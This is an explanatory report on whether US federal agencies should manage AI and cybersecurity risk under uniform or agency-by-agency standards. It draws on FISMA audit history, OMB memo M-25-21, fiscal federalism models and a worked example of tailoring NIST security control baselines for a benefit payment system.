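# Uniform or agency-by-agency AI risk standards: what the audit record of US federal cybersecurity shows

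## Who sets and who applies security and AI rules in US federal agencies

Central bodies in the executive branch of the US government write rules that every agency must follow to manage the risks of its computer systems and of the artificial intelligence (AI) it uses. Each agency decides how those rules apply to its own systems. The present arrangement for computer security dates from 2002, and auditors have reported on it for more than two decades. The AI arrangement is only a few years old. The security record is therefore a natural place to look for evidence on the open question of whether agencies should manage AI risk under a uniform standard, which all apply in the same way, or agency by agency, with each deciding how to classify, test and accept its own risks.

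The question concerns the government's own use of AI, not its regulation of private firms. The main AI rule is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets security and AI policy for agencies. The memorandum "governs only agencies' own use of AI". It does not apply when an agency examines a company's AI tool to find out whether the tool breaks the law, but it does apply if the agency uses the same tool to assess somebody else.

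### Who may order whom

Federal security rules are based on FISMA, a name shared by the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 and the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which largely superseded it. The U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary* gives the top role to the director of OMB, who develops security policy, oversees how agencies carry it out and may act to hold them accountable.

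The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the technical standards and guidelines but cannot compel agencies to follow them. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST, prescribes the binding standards, subject to the President's direction and in coordination with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). An agency head may adopt stricter standards if they include the binding minimum.

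The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), can issue binding operational directives that require civilian agencies to take specific actions against a known threat, vulnerability or risk. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) describes one from June 2026, which requires agencies to fix security flaws on timelines that depend on risk. For a substantial threat, DHS can also issue an emergency directive telling an agency head to take any lawful action needed to protect a system. However, OMB may revise or repeal a binding directive that departs from its policies, and DHS may neither contradict the Commerce standards nor tell Commerce what to put in them.

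Legal responsibility for security stays with the head of each agency. The U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* requires the agency head to provide protections "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" that a breach would cause, and to comply with everything the central bodies issue. The agency head delegates authority over compliance to a chief information officer (CIO), who appoints a senior security officer with security as a primary duty.

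Two kinds of auditor then review the result. An inspector general (IG), the independent auditor inside an agency, must evaluate its security program every year and test a representative subset of its systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, must evaluate agencies' security periodically under the U.S. Code (2023). These auditors can embarrass an agency but can't order it to change. GAO's *OMB Should Update Inspector General Reporting Guidance to Increase Rating Consistency* (2022) reports that GAO had made about 3,800 cybersecurity recommendations since 2010, and that agencies had still not carried out about 880 of them in January 2022. In the same report, GAO asked OMB to clarify its guidance to IGs and adopt a more precise rating scale. OMB declined, partly because it wanted IGs to keep the flexibility to adapt their reviews.

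The chain of command for AI is shorter. OMB writes the rules, and its memo M-25-21 gives neither NIST nor CISA a separate role, although AI tools that run on an agency's network still fall under the ordinary security rules. Each agency head names a chief AI officer, who may be an existing official such as the CIO. This officer sets up the process for classifying AI uses, tracks the results and can overrule a colleague who has judged a use low-risk. OMB also chairs a council of chief AI officers, which handles coordination and shares templates and technical resources but does not approve or reject an agency's AI.

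Chief AI officers have the awkward job of both promoting AI and policing it. According to an April 2025 fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, they should be "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". FISMA's security officers have a narrower role. M-25-21 does not require agencies to employ anyone whose main duty is AI risk.

Outside checks are also weaker for AI than for cybersecurity. OMB can ask for records, and agencies must report to it within 30 days of waiving a safeguard, but OMB does not approve these waivers beforehand. The memorandum has no equivalent of the IG's yearly security evaluation and relies instead on a reviewer within the agency who did not help develop the AI. Under the U.S. Code, GAO can still evaluate any federal program on its own initiative, and must do so when either house of Congress orders an evaluation or a committee with jurisdiction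 requests one.

Military and intelligence systems mostly follow separate rules. M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and most of OMB's and DHS's powers under FISMA do not extend to those systems. GAO excludes the Department of Defense from its performance figures. The security record therefore mainly covers 23 civilian agencies, which are the 24 largest agencies named in the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990 (the CFO Act agencies) minus Defense.

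### How the arrangement developed

GAO added information security to its government-wide high-risk list in 1997, and it was still there in the April 2023 update, according to GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024). Congress passed the first FISMA in December 2002 and the second in December 2014. The 2014 act clarified and expanded DHS's government-wide responsibilities, including issuing binding directives.

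Later amendments to FISMA moved more power towards the centre, leaving agencies with noticeably less discretion in 2022 than in 2003. The legislative history in the U.S. Code shows that Congress added emergency directives in 2015 and, in 2018, required agency heads to comply with orders that exclude or remove risky suppliers. A 2021 amendment let DHS hunt for threats inside agency networks without the agency's permission, and run an agency's whole security program if the agency asks.

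Rules for agencies' AI began in 2020, when the AI in Government Act required OMB to issue guidance and Executive Order 13960 set out principles for trustworthy use. The order did not cover the independent regulatory agencies, which M-25-21 now covers. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 put the use case inventory, an agency's yearly public list of how it uses AI, into law.

In March 2024 OMB issued M-24-10, which set safeguards for AI that affected people's safety or rights. M-25-21 replaced it on 3 April 2025, after a change of president. IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* explains that the new memorandum has one category, high-impact AI, where the old one had two. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or similarly significant effects. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal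 AI policy* noted that agencies kept the power to exempt a use from particular safeguards, because OMB had retained the procedure for doing so.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the safeguards in place. As of late June 2026, OMB's published list of memoranda contained no replacement for M-25-21. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December memorandum on buying large language models, builds on M-25-21. It advises agencies to check even free open-source models against M-25-21 before using them.

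### Five choices behind "uniform or local"

Choosing between uniform and agency-by-agency standards involves at least five decisions, and a government can centralize some of them without the others. They are who defines the risk categories, who sets the minimum safeguards for each category, who picks the tools, who accepts the remaining risk, and who checks the result.

| Choice | Security | AI |
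|---|---|---|
| Define the risk categories | NIST and the Secretary of Commerce; agencies place each system in a category | OMB; agencies decide whether each use is high-impact |
| Set the minimum | NIST and the Secretary of Commerce, with OMB policies and CISA directives on top | OMB; a chief AI officer may waive parts of it for a particular use |
| Pick the tools | Agencies; CISA offers shared ones | Agencies, with OMB guidance on buying |
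| Accept the remaining risk | A senior agency official | An agency official at the "lowest appropriate level" |
| Check the result | IG every year, GAO periodically | A reviewer inside the agency; OMB on request; GAO if it chooses or Congress asks |

The first row leaves out the distinction between defining a category and deciding what falls into it. In both security and AI, the centre defines the categories and agencies do most of the classifying. In security, NIST writes the standards that all agencies use to categorize their information and systems, as the U.S. Code requires, but an agency official still has to decide which category a payroll database, for example, belongs in. Two agencies can follow the same definition faithfully and classify similar systems differently.

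Under OMB's M-25-21, AI is presumed to be high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for federal employment decisions, including pre-employment screening. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, told agencies that AI supporting applicant evaluation, or quality control before a job offer, likely falls outside the category that needs more scrutiny. The two positions are consistent if AI that helps a human evaluator is not a "principal basis" for the decision. That depends on the facts of each use, and under M-25-21 the agency makes that judgement. OPM has in effect offered agencies a common answer for one kind of use, while OMB's definition remains unchanged.

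Congress wrote in FISMA's statement of purposes, in the U.S. Code, that the choice of specific security products "should be left to individual agencies".

Agencies also accept the risk that safeguards do not remove. In security, they do this through an authorization to operate, in which a senior official allows a system to run and takes responsibility for that risk. GAO counted 6,218 systems at the 23 civilian agencies in fiscal year 2022, of which 5,959 had an authorization. OMB keeps the acceptance of AI risk separate from the authorization of the underlying system, so a benefits office that wants to use a high-impact AI tool may need one approval for the system and another for using the tool.

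Federal cybersecurity has thus combined common standards with local application. Even the common rules leave room for local judgement, since FISMA requires protection in proportion to risk and lets each agency determine its own minimally acceptable system configurations. The audit record can't show how pure decentralization would perform, because no agency was free to write its own standards from nothing. Poor audit results would not prove that local choice fails, since the common standards may have contributed, and good results would be just as hard to attribute. The record is better evidence of what happens when agencies apply, adjust and vouch for a shared minimum themselves, which is roughly the position M-25-21 puts them in.

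### Dispersion between agencies and inside them

Authority is divided at two levels, which discussions of "agency discretion" tend to conflate. Agencies such as the Treasury and the Department of Justice each interpret the central rules. Within a federated agency, component bureaus also govern their own systems, as the Internal Revenue Service does in the Treasury and the Marshals Service does in Justice. GAO listed breaches at both bureaus among the notable incidents of fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

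Under FISMA, the U.S. Code requires the CIOs of component agencies to carry out their security duties as the department's CIO directs. The same section also requires senior officials to assess the risks to the operations and assets "under their control" and to determine the right level of protection. Both a department's CIO and a bureau chief can therefore claim authority over the bureau's security, the CIO under the first provision and the bureau chief under the second.

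A clearer rule from OMB or NIST might help if the problem is differences between agencies. If the problem is differences within a department, a stronger departmental CIO may help more than another memorandum, because a dozen bureaus each apply the same rule in their own way. A department tightly run from its headquarters can also be uniform internally and still differ a great deal from other departments.

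In M-25-21, OMB tells agencies to let officials at the lowest appropriate level identify, assess, mitigate and accept AI risk, and encourages them to choose officials who are responsible for the mission the AI serves. In a federated department, that will often be someone in a bureau, who is best placed to know what the tool does but also has the most to gain from its use. But only the agency's chief AI officer may waive a required safeguard, and the officer may not delegate that decision.

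## The arguments for one standard and for local choice, and what each predicts

Most of the formal arguments about uniform and local rules come from fiscal federalism, the branch of economics that studies how to divide tasks between central and local governments. Federal agencies differ from the states and cities in that literature, since a veteran who dislikes how the Department of Veterans Affairs handles medical records can't move to a rival department, and agency officials don't run for election. But the basic trade-off still applies. A common rule will fit some agencies badly, while separate rules let each agency ignore how its choices affect the others.

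### The case for local choice

Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, says the economic reason for devolving power is to "adapt public outputs to local tastes and circumstances". The formal version is the decentralization theorem of 1972, which Koethenbuerger revisits. It says that if central provision is no cheaper and one locality's choice does not affect its neighbours, giving each locality the level of service that suits it leaves people at least as well off as giving all localities the same level, and usually better off.

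Agencies differ in their missions much as localities differ in their tastes. A rule that locks an account after a few failed logins might be harmless in a tax office but dangerous in an emergency ward. Langevin (2026) makes the same point about AI in *Who Governs Government AI?*, arguing that the harms from a tool that supports clinical decisions differ from those of a tool that administers benefits, so agencies need room to judge risks in their own setting.

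Local bodies may also know more. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, count the use of local information among the advantages of having several levels of government. But a strong centre could ask agencies what they know and then write a different rule for each. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, gives reasons why central governments tend to treat everyone alike anyway: some local governments have sovereign powers, voters resist a policy that singles out their region for the worst option, and the centre may struggle to monitor many policies at once. Agencies have no sovereign powers against OMB, but the monitoring problem still applies. Federal security standards already vary by risk category, so "one standard" need not mean identical safeguards for a payroll database and a public web page.

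Local choice also lets agencies run experiments in parallel. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state could "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". As Strumpf explains, a centre that must apply one policy everywhere can test only one at a time. If 23 civilian agencies each try their own way of reviewing systems, a bad method does limited damage and other agencies can copy a good one.

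### The case for one standard

Both of the theorem's conditions are doubtful for connected computer systems. One concerns spillovers, the benefits or harms that one jurisdiction's choice brings to its neighbours. Agrawal and colleagues summarize a 2003 model by Besley and Coate, in which two communities value a public service differently. In the model, local choice is better when spillovers are weak, and central provision is better when they are strong. With weak spillovers, the communities gain more from a service fitted to each than they lose by ignoring their effects on each other.

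The form of the spillover matters as well as its size. Economists usually assume that a shared good is the sum of everybody's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered two other rules. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines the result, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, the largest contribution determines the result, so a single success serves everybody.

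Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies this scheme to computer systems. If an intruder can get into several connected networks through any one of them, extra effort by the better-defended agencies doesn't make any of them safer. The agency with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost then sets the level of security for all. Suppose three agencies value a working system equally, but a unit of effort costs them 1, 2 and 6. Without a common rule, all three settle at or below the level that suits the agency with a cost of 6. The best level for the group is higher, because it depends on the average cost, which is 3. Adding agencies tends to make this worse, because a larger group is more likely to include one with very high costs.

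The weakest-link model gives only limited support for central rules. Varian shows that identical parties can reach the socially best level of effort on their own, and Hirshleifer finds that voluntary effort falls short by less when the outcome depends on the lowest effort than when it depends on the total. The case for a common minimum therefore depends on how much agencies differ in what they stand to lose and what protection costs them. Varian's remedy is a standard of due care, under which a party that falls short must pay for the damage to others. FISMA sets minimum standards but does not make an agency that falls short compensate the other agencies it harms.

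How much one agency's mistakes affect others depends on the system. Two agencies that exchange data through a shared login are exposed to each other's mistakes, while a laboratory machine with no outside connection is not. An AI tool that misjudges benefit claims mostly harms applicants to the agency using it, although several agencies may buy the same faulty tool.

The condition about cost is not met wherever agencies use the same product. *Rethinking FISMA and Federal Information Security Policy* (Silvers 2006) describes how the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, arranged a purchase-card program with five banks. Agencies that chose Citibank could analyse their spending in a Citibank database. If FISMA covered the database and twelve agencies used it, twelve teams might have to assess it and could make conflicting demands of the bank. In practice,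 and arguably worse, neither GSA nor the State Department, which used the database, had assessed it against FISMA's requirements. GAO wrote in one report that both were responsible, and State doubted that the law applied. Silvers wanted a central official in OMB to settle such questions once for all agencies.

Expertise is scarce too. Langevin expects that if each agency designs its own process for managing AI risk, the results will diverge "according to capacity rather than mission need". Langevin accepts that agencies face different risks but sees much less reason for their procedures to differ. Langevin also warns that OMB may struggle to oversee agencies unless their procedures are somewhat consistent.

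Consistent procedures also make results comparable. If one agency counts a safeguard as tested after reading the paperwork and another does so only after trying to break in, nobody can tell from their figures which agency is safer. People who want to learn from local experiments need common measures as much as supporters of uniform rules do.

### Why experiments may not produce learning

Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, questioned whether federalism promotes innovation. A politician seeking re-election has little reason to risk an untried policy when they can copy a neighbour's success later. Clowney, in *Property in Law*, argues that other jurisdictions share the benefits of a successful experiment, but the innovator alone bears the consequences of a failure. Clowney admits that there is little data to support this view, since nobody can measure experiments that did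 not happen. Security officers do not face voters, but a failed experiment could lead to a breach while they are in charge, and the reward for a successful one is that no breach occurs.

Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, model why a district might wait for another to experiment. Each of two districts decides whether to run an experiment that costs *k* and succeeds with probability *p*. Success adds 1 to the value of a policy, and either district may then adopt the other's policy. If *p* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.3, a district on its own would experiment, since its expected gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost. But if an identical neighbour is already experimenting, a second experiment helps only when the neighbour's fails and the new one succeeds. The expected gain is then 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which is less than the cost, so the district waits. Yet the second experiment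 would be worth 0.5 to the two districts together, more than it costs, because both could use the result.

Districts are less tempted to rely on each other's experiments when their needs differ, because a policy designed for somebody else is less useful. A district may therefore deliberately choose an experiment that suits its neighbour badly, even if another would serve it better, so that the neighbour has to run its own. Both would do best if each instead moved its experiment closer to the other's needs. A chief information officer seems unlikely to choose an awkward safeguard just to stop another department from copying it, so this part of the model probably transfers poorly to agencies. However, an agency can easily make its method useless elsewhere unintentionally, by building it around its own forms and software.

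In Strumpf's model, the centre experiments more than local governments do when a policy is likely to have the same results everywhere, and the gap grows with the number of local governments. Local choice can produce more experimentation when there are several untried policies, because each government learns more by testing a new one than by repeating its neighbour's test. By that logic, the centre should lead the search for better ways to do routine work that is similar everywhere, such as installing security updates. The case for local experiments is stronger for unusual systems, or where there are many plausible approaches.

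The prospect of a uniform policy can also encourage local experiments. Callander and Harstad model a government that lets districts experiment and then imposes one district's policy on all of them. Imposing one policy is wasteful in itself, since a district may have to give up a policy that suits it, but districts that expect this may compete to have their own policy chosen. In the model, this expectation strengthens the incentive to experiment when success is unlikely, but can weaken it when success is likely, because the central government may discard a policy that worked. Stanford GSB (2015) gives the example of Massachusetts, whose approach to health care the federal government later drew on. For agencies, the equivalent would be NIST or OMB making one agency's successful method the rule for all.

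These models assume that everyone can see how an experiment turned out, which is often untrue in security. Silvers reports that the Department of the Interior told OMB in 2004 that 83% of its systems had effective security and privacy controls. A federal judge then found numerous vulnerabilities that cast doubt on the department's certifications. Another agency that copied Interior's methods because of the 83% figure would have learned the wrong lesson. Rigorous tests may also need a central organizer. Wiseman and Owen looked at policy experiments in fields including agriculture, education and welfare, and federal agencies, not the states, designed and largely ran the rigorous examples they highlight.

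Agencies don't learn of even good evidence unless someone shares it. Silvers wanted the new OMB official to survey agencies and tell them which methods worked. The council of chief AI officers does part of that job by sharing templates, but agencies still need to know whether a template has worked for anyone.

### A model with two agencies

A made-up example shows the tradeoff between one standard and local choice. Agency A needs safeguards with a stringency of 4, and agency B needs 8. Each agency's loss is the square of the difference between the stringency it has and the stringency it needs. Being too strict does as much harm as being too lax, because unnecessary safeguards delay useful work.

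A uniform standard of 6 is 2 away from both agencies' ideals, so each agency loses 4 and the total loss is 8. Under local choice, each agency aims for its own ideal but misses by 2, and is equally likely to end up too high or too low. Each agency again loses 4, so the total loss is also 8.

Suppose agencies can choose freely above a common floor of 4. If A errs downwards and picks 2, the floor raises its standard to 4, its ideal, and it loses nothing. If it errs upwards and picks 6, it loses 4, so its average loss is 2. B picks 6 or 10, both above the floor, and still loses 4. The total loss is 6, lower than under either alternative. In security, the equivalent of this floor is a baseline, the minimum set of safeguards required for every system in a given risk category.

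The ranking depends on the size of the errors and on whether the agencies share a network. The last two rows of the table add a spillover, an extra loss for each point by which the less strict agency falls below 6.

| Assumptions | Uniform standard of 6 | Local choice | Local choice above a floor of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of 1 | 8 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Errors of 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Errors of 3 | 8 | 18 | 13.5 |
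| Errors of 2, spillover cost of 1 per point | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Errors of 2, spillover cost of 3 per point | 8 | 14 | 9 |

With no spillover, the floor does better than the uniform standard until errors reach about 2.3. In the last row the uniform standard does better, but only because the floor is too low. Raising the floor to 5 brings its cost down to 8, and a floor of 5.5 does slightly better than the uniform standard. Strong spillovers are therefore a reason to raise the minimum, but not necessarily to make every agency do the same thing.

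How much a floor helps also depends on the direction of the errors. If both agencies always err downwards by 2, perhaps because the officials who accept the risk also want the system running, a floor of 4 reduces the loss under local choice from 8 to 4. The floor has no effect if both always err upwards.

The example favours the centre by assuming it knows that the right compromise is 6. If the centre also made an error of 2 and set the standard at 4 or 8, the uniform rule would produce a loss of 16. But the example also assumes very different needs, which makes a uniform rule look worse. If the two ideals were 5 and 7, a uniform standard of 6 would produce a loss of only 2.

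The errors would shrink as agencies learned. If they halved from 2 to 1, the loss from local choice would fall from 8 to 2, and most of the case for a uniform standard would disappear. That case therefore depends heavily on whether two decades of practice have made agencies better at judging and managing their own risks.

### What to look for in the audits

Auditors score security programs and record weaknesses, including ones they have reported before, but they do not measure stringency. The two accounts of local choice predict different patterns in these scores and weaknesses.

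| Evidence | If local choice produced learning | If it mainly produced inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Rise over time | Stay flat |
| Repeat findings | Become less common | Keep coming back |
| Good practices | Spread from one agency to others | Stay where they began |
| Differences between agencies | Track mission and risk | Track capacity, or who did the audit |

None of these is decisive alone. Scores can rise because agencies get better at the test, or because the test changes. The spread of a practice is evidence for central direction if it follows an order from OMB or CISA, but evidence of learning between agencies if they copied it before the order. Differences between agencies are the hardest to interpret, since an agency with a more dangerous mission may also have a larger budget and a stricter inspector general.

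Poor results could also have causes that have little to do with who sets the standard. Silvers points out that FISMA itself gave agencies no new money, and quotes the Interior Department's inspector general calling it "sort of an unfunded mandate". If money is the main problem, a uniform rule without funding will also fail. Old systems could be another cause, because some cannot support newer safeguards, whoever requires them. If so, weaknesses should cluster in the oldest systems, even in departments with strong central control.

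Weak enforcement is perhaps the most important rival explanation. OMB could punish an agency by cutting its technology budget, but Silvers argues that this would damage the systems that need improvement. Punishing almost every agency was also implausible, and 22 of the 24 major agencies had not substantially completed their FISMA obligations when Silvers wrote. Comparing requirements that left agencies no choice with those they could adapt could help separate weak enforcement from the effects of discretion. If agencies missed both kinds about as often, discretion was probably not the main problem.

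## How agencies tailor a common set of security controls

Federal security standards require agencies to start from a baseline, a set of safeguards (called controls) that NIST has chosen for systems with a given level of risk. Agencies may then drop some controls, replace others and fill in many of the details themselves, if they can justify each change. NIST divides the work of securing a system into seven steps: preparing, categorizing the system, selecting controls, implementing them, assessing whether they work, authorizing the system and monitoring it.

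Suppose an agency is tailoring security controls for the system that pays its monthly disability benefit. The system stores claimants' bank details and medical evidence, works out what each person is due, and sends the payments. Staff in a few small field offices also use it to correct claimants' records.

### Rating the possible harm

The agency begins by deciding how much harm a security failure could do. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), a binding standard known as FIPS 199, requires it to consider three kinds of failure. A loss of confidentiality means information reaches people who should not have it. A loss of integrity means somebody wrongly changes or destroys the information, and a loss of availability means people can't get it when they need it.

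The agency rates the potential harm from each kind of failure for each type of information on the system. Harm is low if the effect would be limited, for example if the agency could still do its main work but noticeably less well. It is moderate if the effect would be serious, such as a significant financial loss. It is high if the effect would be severe or catastrophic, so that the agency could not perform one of its primary functions or people might die. The system's rating for each kind of failure is the highest rating given to any type of information on it.

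| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank details and medical evidence | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Public guidance on who qualifies | Not applicable | Moderate | Low |
| Staff schedules | Low | Low | Low |
| Whole system | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

Availability is rated low because the system pays only once a month, so an outage of a few days would probably not delay a payment. NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), known as FIPS 200, sets a system's overall impact level at the highest of its three ratings, so this is a moderate-impact system. NIST uses the highest rating because one kind of failure usually leads to another. For example, an intruder who steals an administrator's password can then alter payments.

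These definitions leave a lot to judgement. NIST sets no dollar threshold between a "significant" financial loss (moderate) and a "major" one (high), and it tells agencies to apply the definitions in the context of their own organization and the national interest. A loss that would severely damage a small agency might have little effect on the Social Security Administration. Agencies can also raise a rating. In one of NIST's examples, managers at a power plant raise a control system's confidentiality rating from low to moderate because the first rating understated the harm from disclosing how the system works.

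### Selecting the baseline

FIPS 200 requires the agency to use every control in the baseline for the system's impact level, unless NIST's tailoring guidance allows an exception. NIST notes in the standard that FISMA has no provision for waivers. The current baselines are in NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). They did not change when NIST (2025) revised its wider catalog of controls in August 2025.

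According to cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*, the low baseline contains 149 controls and enhancements, the moderate baseline 287 and the high baseline 370. An enhancement adds to a control. For example, an agency that must manage user accounts may also have to automate part of that work. Without enhancements, the totals are 131, 177 and 188. Moving from moderate to high therefore mostly means applying the same controls more thoroughly.

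The impact level matters more than any single tailoring decision. If the agency had rated everything on the payment system low, it would have removed 138 controls and enhancements and had to defend only a handful of ratings. Tailoring out the same 138 would require an explanation for each. An agency that wants to save work therefore gains more from a low rating than from aggressive tailoring.

An unaltered baseline can also be too weak. NIST designed the baselines for networked, general-purpose systems with several users, run by organizations with the resources to implement the controls. It did not design them for threats from insiders or from advanced attackers who stay in a network for a long time, and it expects agencies that face these threats to add controls. Because a dishonest employee could abuse a system that sends out money, the agency in the example adds dual authorization, which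 is in NIST's catalog but in none of the baselines. A second official at headquarters must approve any single payment above $10,000.

A baseline is closer to a default than to the fixed floor in the two-agency model. NIST defines it as a set of minimum controls, but also describes it as a starting point from which agencies may add or remove controls.

### Adapting the baseline

An agency can remove the control on wireless access for a payment system that has no wireless connections. NIST allows this for any control that concerns a technology the system doesn't use.

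Separation of duties, a control in the moderate baseline, is harder to apply. It stops one employee from handling a whole transaction alone, but a field office with two staff can't always divide the work. The agency instead has a supervisor at headquarters review every change of bank details before the next payment goes out. NIST calls such a substitute a compensating control, and suggests more frequent auditing for small organizations that cannot separate duties. The agency must explain why it could not use the original control and how the substitute gives comparable protection. It must also assess and accept any risk from the substitute.

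The agency also sets a parameter, a value that NIST leaves for agencies to fill in. The moderate baseline requires agencies to disable accounts that have been unused for a set period, and this agency chooses 35 days because some staff log in only for the monthly payment run. Another agency could choose 90 days and still have the same control on its list. A very long period would make the control almost useless, so comparing lists of controls alone doesn't show whether two agencies are equally strict.

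NIST lets agencies downgrade a control that supports only one of confidentiality, integrity or availability if the system's rating for that one is lower than its overall level. It lists 39 candidates for availability, 10 for confidentiality and 7 for integrity. The availability candidates include a standby processing site. The payment agency, whose system has a low availability rating, could also drop that site if its risk assessment supported the decision. This partly reverses the effect of applying the highest rating to the whole system.

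Some controls need no work on the system itself. The department may already screen employees and guard the data center, and the payment system can inherit these "common controls". NIST expects common controls to save money and make protection more standardized than separate versions for each system would. FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, applies a similar idea across agencies. But the system's owner still has to decide whether an inherited control is good enough, and a weak one exposes every system that relies on it.

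The agency records all these decisions in a system security plan, which must account for every control in the baseline. If the agency removes a control, it records why, and the responsible officials approve the reason along with the plan. Agencies may not remove controls arbitrarily, or remove any control that an applicable law or policy requires. OMB can also forbid agencies from tailoring particular controls.

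NIST also lets agencies weigh cost when they choose controls, and lets them use a compensating control when the original is not cost-effective. Tailoring can therefore reflect an agency's resources as well as its mission. A poorly funded agency may end up with different safeguards from a well-funded one, even if both follow the guidance and run similar systems.

### Assessing and authorizing the system

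Once the agency has put the controls in place, assessors check whether they work. Suppose they find that the old database stores bank details unencrypted. The moderate baseline requires encryption, but the agency can't add it until it replaces the database. The agency still needs that protection, so it does not tailor the control out. It records the control as unmet, plans to replace the database by 30 September 2027 and restricts access to the files until then. FIPS 200 requires agencies to write plans of action to correct such deficiencies.

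A senior official then decides whether to authorize the system. Here, the official judges that a few more months without encryption would do less harm than stopping the benefit, and accepts the risk until the planned date. The official knows that protection is missing in the meantime, whereas in the field offices the official accepted a compensating control because they judged that it would do roughly the same job.

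The number of failed controls is a poor measure of a system's risk. Assessors have traditionally marked each control as satisfied or not, but NIST points out that several controls often work together, so one failure may not affect the protection an agency needs. For example, an unencrypted file that only two administrators can open is less of a risk than one that anybody on the network can copy. Marking the encryption control as failed in both cases does little to help the official judge the risk.

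The process continues after authorization, because a change to the system can undermine an earlier decision. If field staff start using tablets on the office's wireless network, the agency can no longer leave out the wireless control. If the program moves from monthly to daily payments, the low availability rating will be hard to defend.

### How auditors can tell tailoring from neglect

An auditor who finds that a system lacks a control can't tell from that alone whether the agency did anything wrong. The control may not apply, or another safeguard may serve the same purpose. But the agency may also have given the system too low a risk rating, left the control out without explanation, or accepted the weakness with no intention of fixing it.

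Misclassification is the hardest of these to detect, because an agency that wrongly rates the payment system as low-impact can still implement all 149 controls and enhancements in the low baseline and pass every test. An auditor has to check what information the system actually holds. If the database contains medical evidence that the agency never listed, the agency based its rating on incomplete facts. The auditor can also compare the ratings with NIST's separate guidance on common types of information and with the ratings of similar systems elsewhere. The agency should be able to explain any difference, although a difference does not prove an error, since agencies may judge harm in their own context. In the example, an auditor might reasonably ask what would happen if the outage fell on payment day.

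Undocumented omissions are easier to find, because the auditor can compare the plan with the baseline line by line and look for controls that the agency neither implemented nor explained. The auditor can also check dates, since a reason written after the auditor asked for it is weak evidence that anyone considered the risk beforehand. The stated reason also has to be true. If the agency left out the wireless control because the system supposedly had no wireless access, and a scan finds a wireless access point connected to it, the tailoring is unjustified even though the paperwork is complete.

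When an agency has accepted a weakness, the auditor should check how the deadline for fixing it has changed. A plan to replace the database by September 2027 is credible if the agency has money for the project and has started work. It is much less credible if the deadline was originally 2022 and has moved every year. The standards have no waivers, but an official who keeps renewing the same acceptance has in effect granted one. Some risk always remains even when every control works, and an official may reasonably accept that risk for as long as the system runs. The problem is when an official indefinitely accepts the lack of a control that the agency agrees it needs.

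Compensating controls require the most judgement because NIST gives no measure of "comparable" protection, but the auditor can still test whether the agency does what it promised. For the field offices, the auditor might sample changes to bank details and count how many the supervisor reviewed before the payment went out. If the supervisor reviewed only a third of them, the agency doesn't have the safeguard it described. If nearly all were reviewed, the auditor and the agency may still disagree about whether a review reduces risk as much as separating duties would.

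Much of this depends on the quality of the security plans, which agencies until recently wrote under guidance from 2006. *Developing Security, Privacy, and Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Plans for Systems* (Licata, McWhite and colleagues, 2026) replaced that guidance in June 2026. NIST says the new version emphasizes machine-readable formats that allow automated data collection. If agencies adopt these formats, auditors could search thousands of plans for missing reasons or unusual parameter values, but they would still have to inspect the systems to check whether the reasons were true.

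### Sharing tailored baselines through overlays

Agencies with similar systems can write an overlay instead of each working out the same changes. An overlay is a tailored set of controls for a group of systems that share a technology, mission or environment. It can add, change or remove controls, explain how a control applies to unusual equipment, and set common parameter values. NIST gives the example of industrial control systems, which run physical equipment and differ from the office systems that the baselines mainly suit. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for securing AI systems.

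Several agencies that pay benefits could use an overlay to agree on dual authorization for large payments and a single limit for unused accounts. Each agency would still adapt the overlay to its own system, so a small field office could keep its compensating control. Auditors could compare the agencies more easily, because any remaining difference would be a departure from the agreed overlay.

Overlays are a compromise between one standard for everybody and separate decisions for every system. They suit cases where needs vary more by type of system than by agency, as they probably do for payment systems. They also let agencies reuse a method that has worked elsewhere. But an overlay that wrongly removes a control weakens every system that adopts it, while a mistake in one system's plan affects only that system. Organizations can also fail to coordinate their overlays. NIST runs a repository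 for sharing them, but sharing is voluntary, and NIST warns that widely divergent overlays on the same topic may be counterproductive.

### How authorization varied in fiscal 2022

Agencies differed widely in the share of their systems they had authorized. Eleven had authorized all of them, while one had authorized only 54%. GAO counted 5,959 authorized systems from agencies' own reports, about 95% of the total. The other 259 were running without an authorization, although FIPS 200 requires one. The agency at 54% can't have had more than about 570 systems, or its unauthorized systems alone would have exceeded 259.

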